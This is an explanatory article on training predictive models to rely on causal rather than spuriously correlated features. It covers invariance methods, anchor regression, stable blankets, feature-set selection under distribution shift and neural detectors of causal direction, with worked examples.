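# Training models to rely on causal rather than correlational features

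## What counts as a causal, an anticausal and a merely correlated feature

A predictive model estimates one quantity, the target, from others, its features. The target, usually written Y, can be a diagnosis, the species of an animal in a photograph or the reward that follows an action. Ordinary training favours any feature that improves accuracy on the training data, including features that are linked to the target only by an accident of how the data were collected. A model that relies on such features can fail badly when that link no longer holds. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to design training methods that make models rely on features more dependably related to the target. They take most of their vocabulary from the statistical theory of causation.

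### Cows and pastures

The standard example is a classifier that recognises cows by their pasture. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green fields and most of the camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learnt to sort landscapes by colour.

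Real systems behave similarly. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found that image classifiers recognised cows in alpine pastures with near certainty but missed or mislabelled cows on beaches. They also measured the problem using pictures from camera traps, which fire when an animal passes. Because each camera is fixed, its background hardly changes between pictures. Their classifier got about 19% of images wrong at the locations in its training data and about 41% wrong at new ones.

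The usual training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples. That average does not depend on why a feature predicts the target. If nine in ten cows stand on grass and nine in ten camels on sand, the rule "green means cow" is right 90% of the time, even before the network has learnt anything about the animals' shapes. The grass remains useful after the network has learnt shape, because it helps classify a cow half hidden by a hedge. A model that uses both features therefore has a lower training loss than one that uses shape alone.

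### Causes, effects and confounders

To say what is wrong with the grass one needs a model of what causes what. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the usual definition. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an assignment of the form

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the parents, or direct causes, of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := means that changing the right side alters the left, but forcing a new value on the left does not affect the right. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must not contain loops.

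In an invented example, people who live near a mine breathe dust and go to the nearest hospital, whose scanner leaves a small mark on every chest image.

```
smoking      := U₁
near mine    := U₂
disease      := f(smoking, near mine, U₃)
cough        := g(disease, U₄)
scanner mark := h(near mine, U₅)
```

A model has to predict the disease from smoking, cough and scanner mark, without data on where the patients live. Smoking is a causal feature because changing it would change the disease. The cough is an anticausal feature because the disease influences it, and suppressing the cough with syrup would not change the disease. The scanner mark neither influences the disease nor is influenced by it. The two correlate only because living near the mine influences both, which makes residence a confounder. The mark is also a spurious feature, meaning that its link with the target holds in the training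 data but can fail elsewhere, such as when the hospital replaces its scanner.

"Causal" and "anticausal" describe the direction of causation between a feature and the label, while "spurious" describes how well their correlation holds in new settings. A feature can therefore be both anticausal and spurious. For example, lung disease causes coughing, but a cough predicts lung disease poorly in a hospital with a flu outbreak.

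An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, for example by making everyone stop smoking. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise, as a new scanner would. An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital or one country. Arjovsky and colleagues treat each environment as the same causal model after some intervention, even if nobody intervened on purpose. Most datasets no longer show each example's environment. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, the popular version, deliberately mixed them so that training and test data would look alike. This discarded the information about which patterns hold across writers.

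With these definitions, we can calculate how much ERM relies on an effect. Arjovsky and colleagues use three variables: a cause X₁ with variance σ², a target Y equal to X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both features gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). The effect's weight is 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. Using both features minimizes training loss, with a mean squared error just under 1, compared with 10 or 20 for the cause alone. But these weights change with the environment, while a regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment. Relying on X₂ also makes the predictions absurd if an intervention sets X₂ to a million.

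### Why causal relations might be more stable

You cannot tell which features are causal from correlations in a single dataset. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might influence both. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that all three causal graphs can generate exactly the same joint distribution. Any method for telling them apart therefore has to add an assumption.

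The most common assumption is that mechanisms are independent, meaning that the process that produces each variable from its causes is a separate module. Changing one module leaves the others as they were, and knowing one provides no information about another. For a single cause and effect, this means that the distribution of the cause, P(cause), carries no information about the mechanism, P(effect | cause). Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that turns altitude into temperature is nearly the same in both, so P(temperature | altitude) is too. P(altitude | temperature) differs between them because it depends on how many high stations each country has. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a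 few mechanisms rather than all of them at once.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the consequences for prediction depend on the direction of causation. When the features cause the target, a change in the features' distribution gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X). When the target causes the features, the stable quantity is P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) changes whenever the target becomes more or less common. Suppose that 80% of ill people cough and 20% of healthy people do. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a coughing patient is ill with probability 0.8. Where only a tenth are ill, the probability is 0.31, even though ill and healthy people cough at the same rates as before. The paper's remedy is to model P(X | Y) and then apply Bayes' rule, so an anticausal feature can remain useful if one knows what to correct for.

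Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. It implies that extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model if the features cause the target, because P(X) then contains no information about P(Y | X), but that they might help if the target causes the features. The 2012 paper compared this prediction with results from three earlier studies and found them consistent with it, though it included no new experiments.

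The assumption also has clear exceptions. Lopez-Paz's doctoral thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), lists cases where the effect is itself a statistic of the cause's distribution, such as the scarcity of a gemstone setting its price or the probability of a poker hand setting its expected reward. Missing variables are a more ordinary difficulty. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) stress that a model captures a causal mechanism only if it observes all the mechanism's inputs. In the lung example, the relation between smoking and disease will differ between a mining town and a town without a mine, even though smoking is a true cause and the biology is the same. I expect most practical datasets to be missing inputs in this way.

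Machlanski and colleagues likewise consider it rare for anyone to be able to claim that a feature set includes every cause of the target.

### Three meanings of "causal feature"

Papers in this field use the phrase "causal feature" for three different things, and much apparent disagreement comes from this.

In the strict sense, the causal features are the direct causes of the target, as smoking is of lung disease.

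In work on images, "causal features" often refers instead to the parts of the input that the target produces, as an animal's species produces its shape. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, model image classification this way. The class influences the image through "core" features, which outside interventions cannot alter, and "style" features, which they can. Strictly speaking, the core features are anticausal, because they are effects of the class. Other authors draw the arrow from the shape to the label, and Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, explain how both can be right. The true species causes the shape, but the shape usually causes the label in the dataset, because a person chose the label by looking at the picture. The shape is therefore anticausal if the target is the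 true species and causal if the target is that label.

*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) takes the presence of an object in the scene as the target. Asphalt then counts as a cause of cars, since cars go where roads are, while wheels and shadows count as effects. By the same reasoning, a pasture is a cause of cows, and a cow's own features are effects. A method that kept only direct causes would therefore keep the grass and discard the cow's features, which is the opposite of what most people want.

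The third meaning is invariance. A set of features is invariant if the distribution of the target given those features is the same in every environment considered. Arjovsky and colleagues treat invariance as the main feature of causation, partly because some scientific laws have no obvious causal direction. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, holds across experimental conditions, but it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which.

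*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses a skin-cancer example that shows how causes, effects and invariant features differ. The disease has two groups of causes, GP and SE, and produces two groups of symptoms, MC and MT. The training and deployment populations differ in skin tone, which changes how the disease shows up in MC. If MT is unaffected, the largest invariant set is GP, SE and MT. This set may well predict better than the causes alone, because it includes informative symptoms. If MT shifts too, only the causes remain invariant.

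Direct causes and invariant features coincide only when the environments are varied enough. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across every valid intervention, meaning roughly every change that leaves the target's own mechanism intact, exactly when it uses the direct causes and nothing else. A handful of real environments contains far fewer changes, so other features can also pass the test. Some of these, like MT, are harmless, but *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) points out that a hidden confounder can keep a non-causal link stable in every observed environment. For example, if all the training hospitals serve mining towns and use the same scanners, the scanner mark will look invariant. Even a model with no features can be invariant, though it predicts poorly.

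### The 2016 proposal and the work on invariance

In a short passage on future research in section 7.5 of his thesis, Lopez-Paz suggests that a test for causal direction could guide training. The suggestion builds on direction detectors, models that take samples of two variables and estimate which one causes the other. He writes that a differentiable detector could act as a "causal regularizer". A regulariser is a term in the training loss that penalises unwanted solutions, and differentiability matters because training adjusts a network by following the gradient of its loss. Lopez-Paz proposes using such a detector to "promote learning (anti)causal features in unsupervised learning algorithms", where the data have no labels. He also suggests using it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by acting, to promote causal or anticausal interventions with respect to some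 effect of interest.

The proposal is two sentences long and leaves a good deal open. The user must decide which direction to encourage, as the prefix "(anti)" indicates, and for recognising cars the anticausal features, such as wheels, seem the better choice. Unlabelled data also have no given target, so the user needs a substitute before features can be classed as causal or anticausal. The detector named in the passage, the Randomized Causation Coefficient, used a random forest as its final classifier in the thesis experiments, which does not supply the gradients that such a penalty needs. The neural detector that Lopez-Paz and colleagues described the same year does supply gradients, and they again suggested that it could serve as a regularisation term. Their own experiments aimed instead to establish that collections of images contain a detectable causal signal.

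Research on invariance developed alongside this work and involved some of the same people. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) recalls starting from the intuition that causal mechanisms, and classifiers built on them, should be invariant. But many classifiers turned out to predict causes from effects. A later method, Invariant Causal Prediction, searches for subsets of features whose relation to the target is invariant and keeps the features common to all of them. Under suitable assumptions the result contains only direct causes, but Kostin and colleagues note that in practice it is often empty. The search also grows exponentially with the number of variables and makes little sense for pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues, whose team included Lopez-Paz and Bottou from the 2016 image paper, replaced the search with a penalty suitable for neural networks. Their penalty requires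 data from several environments, whereas a direction detector can work on a single dataset if its assumptions about what causes and effects look like are correct.

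## Deciding whether causal features will help under the expected shift

Restricting a model to causal features discards information that would have lowered its error on the training data. Whether the restriction helps depends on how the new data will differ. A hospital about to replace its scanner has good reason to worry about a model that relies on marks the scanner leaves on images, but a hospital that expects older patients and will keep its equipment and record-keeping may have no reason to discard anything. Before choosing a method, one has to work out which relations between the features and the outcome are likely to change, and by how much.

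### The worst-case guarantee

The main theoretical argument for causal features is about worst-case error. Suppose a new environment can differ from the training data through any intervention on the features, however large, while the process that generates the target stays the same. Then no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the best predictor built on all the target's direct causes.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a version of this for squared error. Their theorem applies to any invariant set of features, and the direct causes form such a set as long as nobody intervenes on the target. In the linear case, the allowed environments include one where all the other features are pure noise, so any weight on them adds to the error. The invariant predictor has the same error in every environment, and every other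 linear predictor does at least as badly in that one, so none has a lower worst-case error.

The guarantee for direct causes has two conditions. First, the features must include every direct cause, which fails in the lung example because nobody recorded the mine dust. Second, the mechanism that produces the target must stay the same. A hospital that adopts a new diagnostic threshold breaks this condition even if its patients haven't changed. It is impossible to tell from training data whether the relation will still hold in the new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the relation will hold, and they doubt that any useful guarantee is possible without a similar assumption.

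Even when both conditions hold, the causal predictor can have a lower worst-case error than other predictors and still have a high error. If the causes predict the target only weakly, the causal predictor performs equally poorly in every environment.

### A two-feature example

A small example shows how large a shift must be before the causal predictor does better. X1, U and V are independent standard normal variables, and

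```
Y  := X1 + U
X2 := s·Y + V
```

X1 is a causal feature and X2 is an anticausal one. The link from the target to X2 has strength s, which equals 1 in training and may differ elsewhere. Everything else stays fixed.

The causal predictor is X1 itself. Its error is U, so its mean squared error is 1 for every s.

With both features, the training data allow a better guess. When s = 1, X2 − X1 equals U + V. Since U and V have the same variance, the best estimate of U is half of that difference. Adding it to X1 gives the prediction (X1 + X2)/2. For a general s, the error of this prediction is

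Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = X1(1 − s)/2 + U(1 − s/2) − V/2

The three terms are independent, so the mean squared error is the sum of their variances:

(1 − s)²/4 + (1 − s/2)² + 1/4

| s in the new environment | Error of X1 alone | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The two errors are equal when s² − 3s + 1 = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.38 and s ≈ 2.62. The causal predictor has the lower error only outside that range, so ignoring X2 is the better choice only if the link between Y and X2 loses more than 60% of its strength or grows to more than two and a half times its original strength.

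The average error depends on how much the link varies. If s has mean 1 and standard deviation τ across new environments, the expected error of (X1 + X2)/2 is (1 + τ²)/2, which is below 1 when τ is below 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a model with the same structure and also found that the invariant predictor has the lower average error once the link varies enough between environments.

At s = −1, the feature X2 is as informative as it was in training, and a predictor refitted in that environment would again have an error of 0.5. The error of 3.5 comes from applying the old weights, so even a modest amount of data from the new environment may help more than choosing features cautiously.

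In experiments, models that use all features often do better under moderate shifts than models that use only causal ones. Nastl and Hardt (2024) found in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that models using every feature did better on all 16 of their real tabular tasks. In their simulations, causal features gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy only under a strong shift.

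### Anchor regression for shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a compromise between using every correlation and guarding against arbitrarily large interventions. Their method needs an anchor, written A, which is an observed variable that influences the others without being influenced by them. Examples are the hospital or the experimental batch. For a linear model with weights b, the method minimises

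E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²]

The residual, Y − Xᵀb, is the prediction error. P_A gives the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict, and Id − P_A gives the rest. If the anchor is a hospital label, P_A of the residual is each hospital's average residual. A large γ therefore penalises a model that predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another.

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, which is ERM for a linear model with squared error. As γ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables regression, which recovers the causal weights if the anchor influences the target only through the features and has no link to hidden confounders. Anchor regression's robustness guarantee holds without those two assumptions, but its weights then cannot be interpreted as causal.

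Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in a linear causal model, the penalised loss equals the worst mean squared error over shifts along the directions the anchor moved the training data. The parameter γ sets the maximum squared size of these shifts, as a multiple of what the anchor produced in those directions. The new data need not include the anchor, and *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) treats its absence as the typical case.

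In one of their examples A is −1 or +1 with equal probability, H is a hidden confounder, and the other noise terms are standard normal, as is H:

```
X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise
```

Least squares gives X a weight of 1.67, because X also carries information about H. The causal weight is 1, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. In the new environment, a constant t replaces A, and the errors follow from the equations.

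| Shift t | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal weight does better than anchor regression only for shifts beyond about 3.5.

The causal weight also protects only against changes in X. If the hidden variable H shifts by t instead, the causal weight has an error of 5 + 4t² and least squares has an error of 3.22 + 1.78t², so the causal weight is worse at every shift size. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same ordering in a separate example with a shifted confounder.

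Anchor regression is also limited, because it protects against shifts in the variables' means but not against changes in slope. In the two-feature example, every variable has mean zero for every value of s, so the average residual is zero in every environment. Using the environment label as the anchor therefore doesn't change the fit.

The largest application so far is in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025), which used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents and extended the method from linear models to boosted decision trees. When the tree version predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, values of γ above 1 reduced the squared error by around 1% in four of the unseen databases. The reduction was around 3% in a Chinese paediatric unit, whose data differed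 most from the other databases.

These percentages are small, but Londschien and colleagues also expressed the gains as numbers of patients. For some databases, a model trained only on local data would need about twice as many patients to match the improved model as to match the unpenalised one.

These gains require a good value of γ, and the usual way of choosing it works poorly for unusual targets. Londschien and colleagues held out one training database at a time and picked the γ with the lowest average error. This typically gave values between 1 and 4, which suited ordinary adult units but were too small for the most dissimilar ones. Setting γ from prior knowledge is also awkward because the best value depends on the ordinary penalty on large weights. In the linear models, making that penalty ten times stronger lowered the best γ by a factor of about ten.

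### Keeping effects that will stay stable

Anchor regression uses a guess about the size of the shift. Knowing where the shift will occur also helps, because an anticausal feature causes trouble only if the shift changes how the target produces it. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) uses this idea to define a feature set called the stable blanket.

*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) describes how to construct a stable blanket. The method starts with all the features and removes every direct effect of the target that an intervention acts on, along with everything downstream of those effects. It then keeps the smallest set of the remaining features that makes the rest uninformative about the target. This set contains the target's direct causes, its undisturbed direct effects and the other causes of those effects. If no features shift, it is the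 Markov blanket, the smallest set that carries all the available information about the target. If interventions act on every feature, only the direct causes are left.

The skin-cancer example from Kostin and colleagues shows what this can gain. In their linear version, X1 and X2 are causes, X3 and X4 are symptoms, and each noise term has variance 1:

```
Y  := X1 + X2 + noise
X3 := Y + noise
X4 := Y + noise
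```

In the new population, the equations for X1, X2 and X3 each gain a constant t, while the one for X4 stays the same. A predictor trained on the old population has these errors in the new one:

| Features used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Causes only (X1, X2) | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom (X1, X2, X4) | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all four features is best up to a shift size of t = √1.5, or about 1.22. Beyond that, using the causes plus the stable symptom is best. Using the causes alone is not best at any shift size.

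Finding the stable symptom from data is harder. Suppose the two training populations differ only in X1. Any feature set containing X1 passes a test of invariance between them, even if it includes the unstable symptom X3. Invariant Causal Prediction keeps only the features shared by all passing sets, so it returns X1 alone. The error of a model using only X1 grows with t in the new population because the model omits X2. More training environments help only if they contain the kind of change that will occur after training.

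Xiang shows that when some variables are hidden, it is not enough for interventions to leave the target alone. The basic construction also requires them to leave alone the features linked to the target through hidden common causes. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that when only some features' mechanisms change, a subset of the stable features can have a lower worst-case error than the full set. It proposes estimating that error for each subset and choosing the subset with the lowest estimate.

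### With a few labelled examples from the new environment

Often a user can narrow the choice to several feature sets but cannot tell which one suits the new environment. Kostin and colleagues studied how many labelled examples from that environment are needed to choose among them. They train one linear predictor per candidate set on the plentiful old data. A candidate's risk margin is its expected error in the new environment minus that of the best candidate.

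The procedure splits the new examples in half. It fits an ordinary regression to the first half and discards any candidate predictor that differs too much from it. If no candidates remain, it returns the regression. Otherwise, it uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a single predictor, drops those far from the combination, and repeats these two steps until it drops no more. The initial comparison with the regression ensures the result is never much worse than training on the new examples alone.

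The procedure can match the best candidate when the margins exceed roughly log(number of candidates)/n, where n is the number of new labelled examples. This assumes that the old data are abundant, that the best candidate is close to the best possible linear model, and that n is at least somewhat larger than the number of features. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require margins of order 1/√n. With n = 100 and ignoring constants, that is a margin of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the procedure.

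Kostin and colleagues also proved that, with two candidates, no algorithm can reliably get its excess error below an eighth of the margin if n is below a constant divided by the margin. This limit has only a modest effect in practice, because two candidates with a small margin predict about equally well. Whether the logarithm is necessary with more than two candidates remains open.

In the skin-cancer example, once t passes 1.22, the all-features model's error exceeds the stable set's by t²/9 − 1/6. A large shift therefore makes the bad candidates easy to spot. With only four new examples, the procedure did worse than the stable set at medium shifts, especially when it had more candidates to consider. With eight examples, it came much closer. At large shifts, it reached the stable set's error of 1/2 even when the candidates included every possible subset.

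Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate feature sets, but real data may not supply that knowledge. In an experiment on the activity of ten genes, Kostin and colleagues found that no feature set passed the invariance test. They therefore had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine predictors, and the logarithm of the number of candidates was nine times as large as it would be with two.

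The intensive-care study gives a rough idea of when to abandon the old data. Londschien and colleagues found that the best approach depended on the number of local patients. With very few, it was best to use the external model unchanged; with more, to refit it on the local data; and with many, to train on local data alone. For creatinine in the paediatric unit, a locally trained model needed fewer than 100 local patients to match the external anchor models.

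### With only unlabelled data from the new environment

Labels can take months to arrive, but the features of new cases are available immediately. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use these unlabelled features to decide when to trust a spurious feature. They start with a target that has an unobserved cause. Another feature may then serve as a proxy for that cause and be useful until something disturbs the proxy.

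In their running example, C1 is the unobserved cause, C2 is an observed cause and X is the proxy:

```
Y := C1 + C2 + noise
X := C1 − C2 + noise
```

All the variables on the right are standard normal. A model trained on undisturbed data has an error of 2 using C2 alone and 1.5 using C2 and X. Shifting the mean of C1 only makes the proxy X more useful. Adding noise to X makes it less useful, and once the variance of the added noise exceeds 2, dropping X gives a lower error. The added noise also raises the variance of X relative to that of C2, and this change can be measured without labels.

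The method learns this kind of rule from many training environments:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate feature set, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure every predictor's error in every training environment.
4. Train a selector, such as a decision tree, that takes the summary and chooses the predictor with the lowest expected error.
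5. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled data and apply the selector.

For datasets with many features, a second version replaces the list of subsets with a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature.

Zuo and Wang tested the first version on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting demand from four weather variables and treating each of 730 days as an environment. Its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for least squares and 35.10 for anchor regression. Invariant Causal Prediction found no usable features and had an error of 47.44. But a more flexible model, which used the same summaries to adjust every weight for each day, had the lowest error, 30.37.

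On US census incomes, with 51 environments (the states and Puerto Rico), the second version had an error of 0.6140, against 0.6165 for least squares. This gain is small compared with the variation between groups of states. The flexible model's error was slightly lower, at 0.6134, but it rose to 1.1792 when Zuo and Wang replaced the model's learned summaries with fixed ones, mainly because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states. Their own method had an error of 0.6152 with the same fixed summaries. Choosing among fixed predictors thus gives up some accuracy but is safer in unfamiliar environments.

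Extra noise in C1 makes X more useful and extra noise in X makes it less useful, but both change the distribution of the observed features in exactly the same way, so no rule based on unlabelled data can tell them apart. The selector also needs training environments in which the proxy sometimes failed, and a batch of new cases large enough to summarise.

### A short decision procedure

1. List the expected differences between the training and deployment environments, and the features whose mechanisms they could change. If the target's own mechanism or definition will change, plan to collect new labels, because the guarantee for causal features no longer applies.
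2. Collect some labelled examples from the new environment if at all possible. Use them to compare a short list of feature sets, always including the full set, and switch to training on local data once there is enough of it.
3. Without labels, use all the features if the expected changes are mild.
4. If particular effects of the target are likely to change a lot, remove them and whatever lies downstream of them. Keep the other effects.
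5. If the changes are mostly shifts in level and the training data record where they come from, try anchor regression with several values of γ. Choose a larger value than cross-validation suggests if the new environment will be unusual.
6. If a proxy has failed in some training environments and held in others, consider a selector based on unlabelled data.
7. Restrict the model to direct causes only if large changes could affect any of the other features, the data include nearly all the important causes, and those causes predict the target well enough to be useful.

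## Training a detector of causal direction

Selecting features by their causal role requires knowing which ones cause the target and which are its effects. A doctor can often sort the columns of a medical record this way, but an image network has hundreds of unnamed hidden features, so sorting them by hand is infeasible. A direction detector uses data to sort them.

### Why correlation does not show direction

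The correlation of X with Y equals the correlation of Y with X, so it gives no information about causal direction. The whole joint distribution does not determine the direction either, as with the storks and the birth rate.

Causal direction can be completely ambiguous when the variables are normally distributed. Suppose X is standard normal and Y := X + N, where N is independent standard normal noise. A second model draws Y from a normal distribution with variance 2 and sets X := Y/2 + M, where M is independent normal noise with variance 1/2. Both models are linear with independent noise, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

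A detector therefore relies on an added assumption, usually that mechanisms are independent. It also has to use more than means, variances and correlations. Lopez-Paz and colleagues note in their 2016 image paper that these statistics are symmetric in the two variables, so any trace of causal direction must lie in finer details of the distribution's shape.

### Two traces of direction

One such trace appears when the noise is uniform instead of normal. Let X and E be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y := X + E. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual E, which ranges from −1 to 1 whatever the value of X. Regressing X on Y gives the line X = Y/2, and its residual behaves differently:

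| Value of Y | Possible values of X | Residual, X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The residual is uncorrelated with Y, but its spread shrinks as Y moves away from zero. The residual is independent of the input only in the true direction.

The additive-noise method infers causal direction by fitting a function in each direction and testing whether the residual is independent of the input. If the residual is independent in only one direction, the method chooses that direction. Otherwise it abstains. *The Randomized Causation Coefficient* (Lopez-Paz, Muandet and Recht, 2014) states this rule for curves as well as lines.

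Without noise there are no residuals to test, but if the relation is monotone, the input's density and the function's slope can still indicate the causal direction. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and let Y := X². The values of Y pile up near 0, where the curve is flat, and their density is 1/(2√y). The slope of the inverse function, X = √Y, is also 1/(2√y), so the input's density matches the function's slope in the wrong direction. In the true direction, the input's density is constant and unrelated to the slope. Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) measures how strongly the input's density is associated with the logarithm of the slope in each direction, and picks the direction where the association is weaker.

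Causal direction can be identified only relative to an assumed family of mechanisms. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, give the example Y := −X + N, where X and N follow a skewed Gumbel distribution. No straight line with independent noise fits these data in reverse, but the curve X := log(1 + e^(−Y)) + M, with independent noise M, fits them perfectly. A method that considers only lines will correctly infer that X causes Y, while one that also considers curves cannot determine the direction. Such exact coincidences are rare among additive-noise models.

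### Learning the traces from synthetic pairs

Each of these rules suits one kind of mechanism. In the 2014 paper, Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed learning such rules from examples. Their method, the Randomized Causation Coefficient, trains a classifier to predict the causal direction from a whole sample of points. Few real pairs come with a known direction, so they generated 5,000 synthetic pairs with 1,000 points each and added a copy of each pair with the columns swapped. They summarised every sample by averaging each of 300 random cosine functions over its points, then trained a random forest to predict the direction from those averages.

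They tested it on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a hand-collected set of real data with known causal directions, such as altitude and temperature or people's age and height. It was right on 79% of the 82 pairs they used. The following year, Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, reached 81.6%. For that version, they chose the synthetic generator's settings to make its output resemble the test pairs, without using the pairs' labels.

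The 2015 paper also gives a guarantee that the classifier's expected loss approaches the lowest its type of model can reach as the number of training pairs and the number of points in each pair grow. This guarantee requires new pairs to come from the same "mother distribution" as the training pairs, and synthetic training data meet that requirement only if the generator resembles the real world.

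Another danger is that a direction detector can itself pick up spurious features, as a competition from the same period suggests. The Randomized Causation Coefficient came third, with a score of 0.73 against the winner's 0.83. The winning entry used hand-made features such as the maximum of X and its number of distinct values. Lopez-Paz and colleagues think some of these features have doubtful relevance to causation and probably helped because of biases in the competition data.

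### The neural causation coefficient

The neural causation coefficient (NCC), which Lopez-Paz and colleagues introduced in the 2016 image paper, replaces the fixed cosines and the random forest with two small networks that train together. For points (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), it computes

NCC = ψ( (1/m) · Σⱼ φ(xⱼ, yⱼ) )

1. The input is a scatterplot, meaning any number of points from the two variables.
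2. The network φ, with two layers of 100 units, turns each point into a list of numbers.
3. The detector averages these lists over all the points. The average has the same length for ten points or ten thousand, and it does not depend on their order.
4. The network ψ, with two more layers, turns the average into a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means that X causes Y, and a value near 1 means the reverse.
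5. The detector repeats the calculation with the columns swapped and combines the results as ½·(1 − NCC(x, y) + NCC(y, x)). This is the estimated probability that X causes Y, and swapping the columns always turns a probability p into 1 − p.

The training pairs are again synthetic. For each pair, the generator draws the cause from a random mixture of one to five normal distributions. The mechanism is a smooth curve, a spline with four or five random knots. The noise is normal, but a second random spline scales it, so its spread varies with the cause. The generator then rescales the effect to mean 0 and variance 1 and outputs the pair twice, as (cause, effect) with the label 0 and as (effect, cause) with the label 1.

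Varying the noise with the input makes the task harder, because the residual's spread then depends on the input even in the true direction. A network that has learnt only the additive-noise rule would often fail on such pairs.

Training took 10,000 steps of 32 scatterplots each. Lopez-Paz and colleagues then picked the network that did best on held-out synthetic pairs and tested it on the 100 Tübingen pairs then available. It was right on 79%. The Randomized Causation Coefficient, which they reran on the same 100 pairs, got 75%; its earlier 81.6% was for a smaller version of the collection. With 100 pairs, either figure has a sampling error of about four points, so the difference is weak evidence that NCC is more accurate. Besides supplying gradients, NCC is fast. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of points, whereas the computing time of the kernel version of the additive-noise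 method grows with the cube of that number.

### Causal and anticausal features in photographs

The same paper applied NCC to image features, using 99,309 photographs from the MSCOCO collection and 20 object classes such as dogs, cars and sofas. An 18-layer ResNet, a standard image network, extracted 512 features from each photograph. A second network, trained on those features, computed a score for each class. Each pair of feature and class gave one scatterplot, in which each point showed one photograph's feature value and class score.

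Each scatterplot ignores the other 511 features, so many of these relations are weak. A detector forced to name a direction would name one even for unrelated variables. Lopez-Paz and colleagues therefore trained a variant of NCC on additional pairs in which they had shuffled one column to destroy the relation, and they labeled these pairs one half. The variant also got 79% on the Tübingen pairs.

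Nobody knows the true causal direction for any of these features, so the test had to be indirect. Many effects of an object's presence are parts of the object, such as a car's wheels, so anticausal features should be found mostly on the object. To check this, the team blacked out the object in each photograph and measured how much each feature changed relative to its usual magnitude. They compared the 1% of features that NCC scored as most anticausal with the 1% it scored as most causal, about five features each per class.

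In all 20 classes, the top 1% of anticausal features responded more to erasing the object than the top 1% of causal features did. With the top 20%, this held in 16 classes. Replacing the NCC score with the ordinary correlation, or its absolute value, produced no such pattern. Causal features had no consistent link to the background, which is less surprising because a background can contain both causes and effects.

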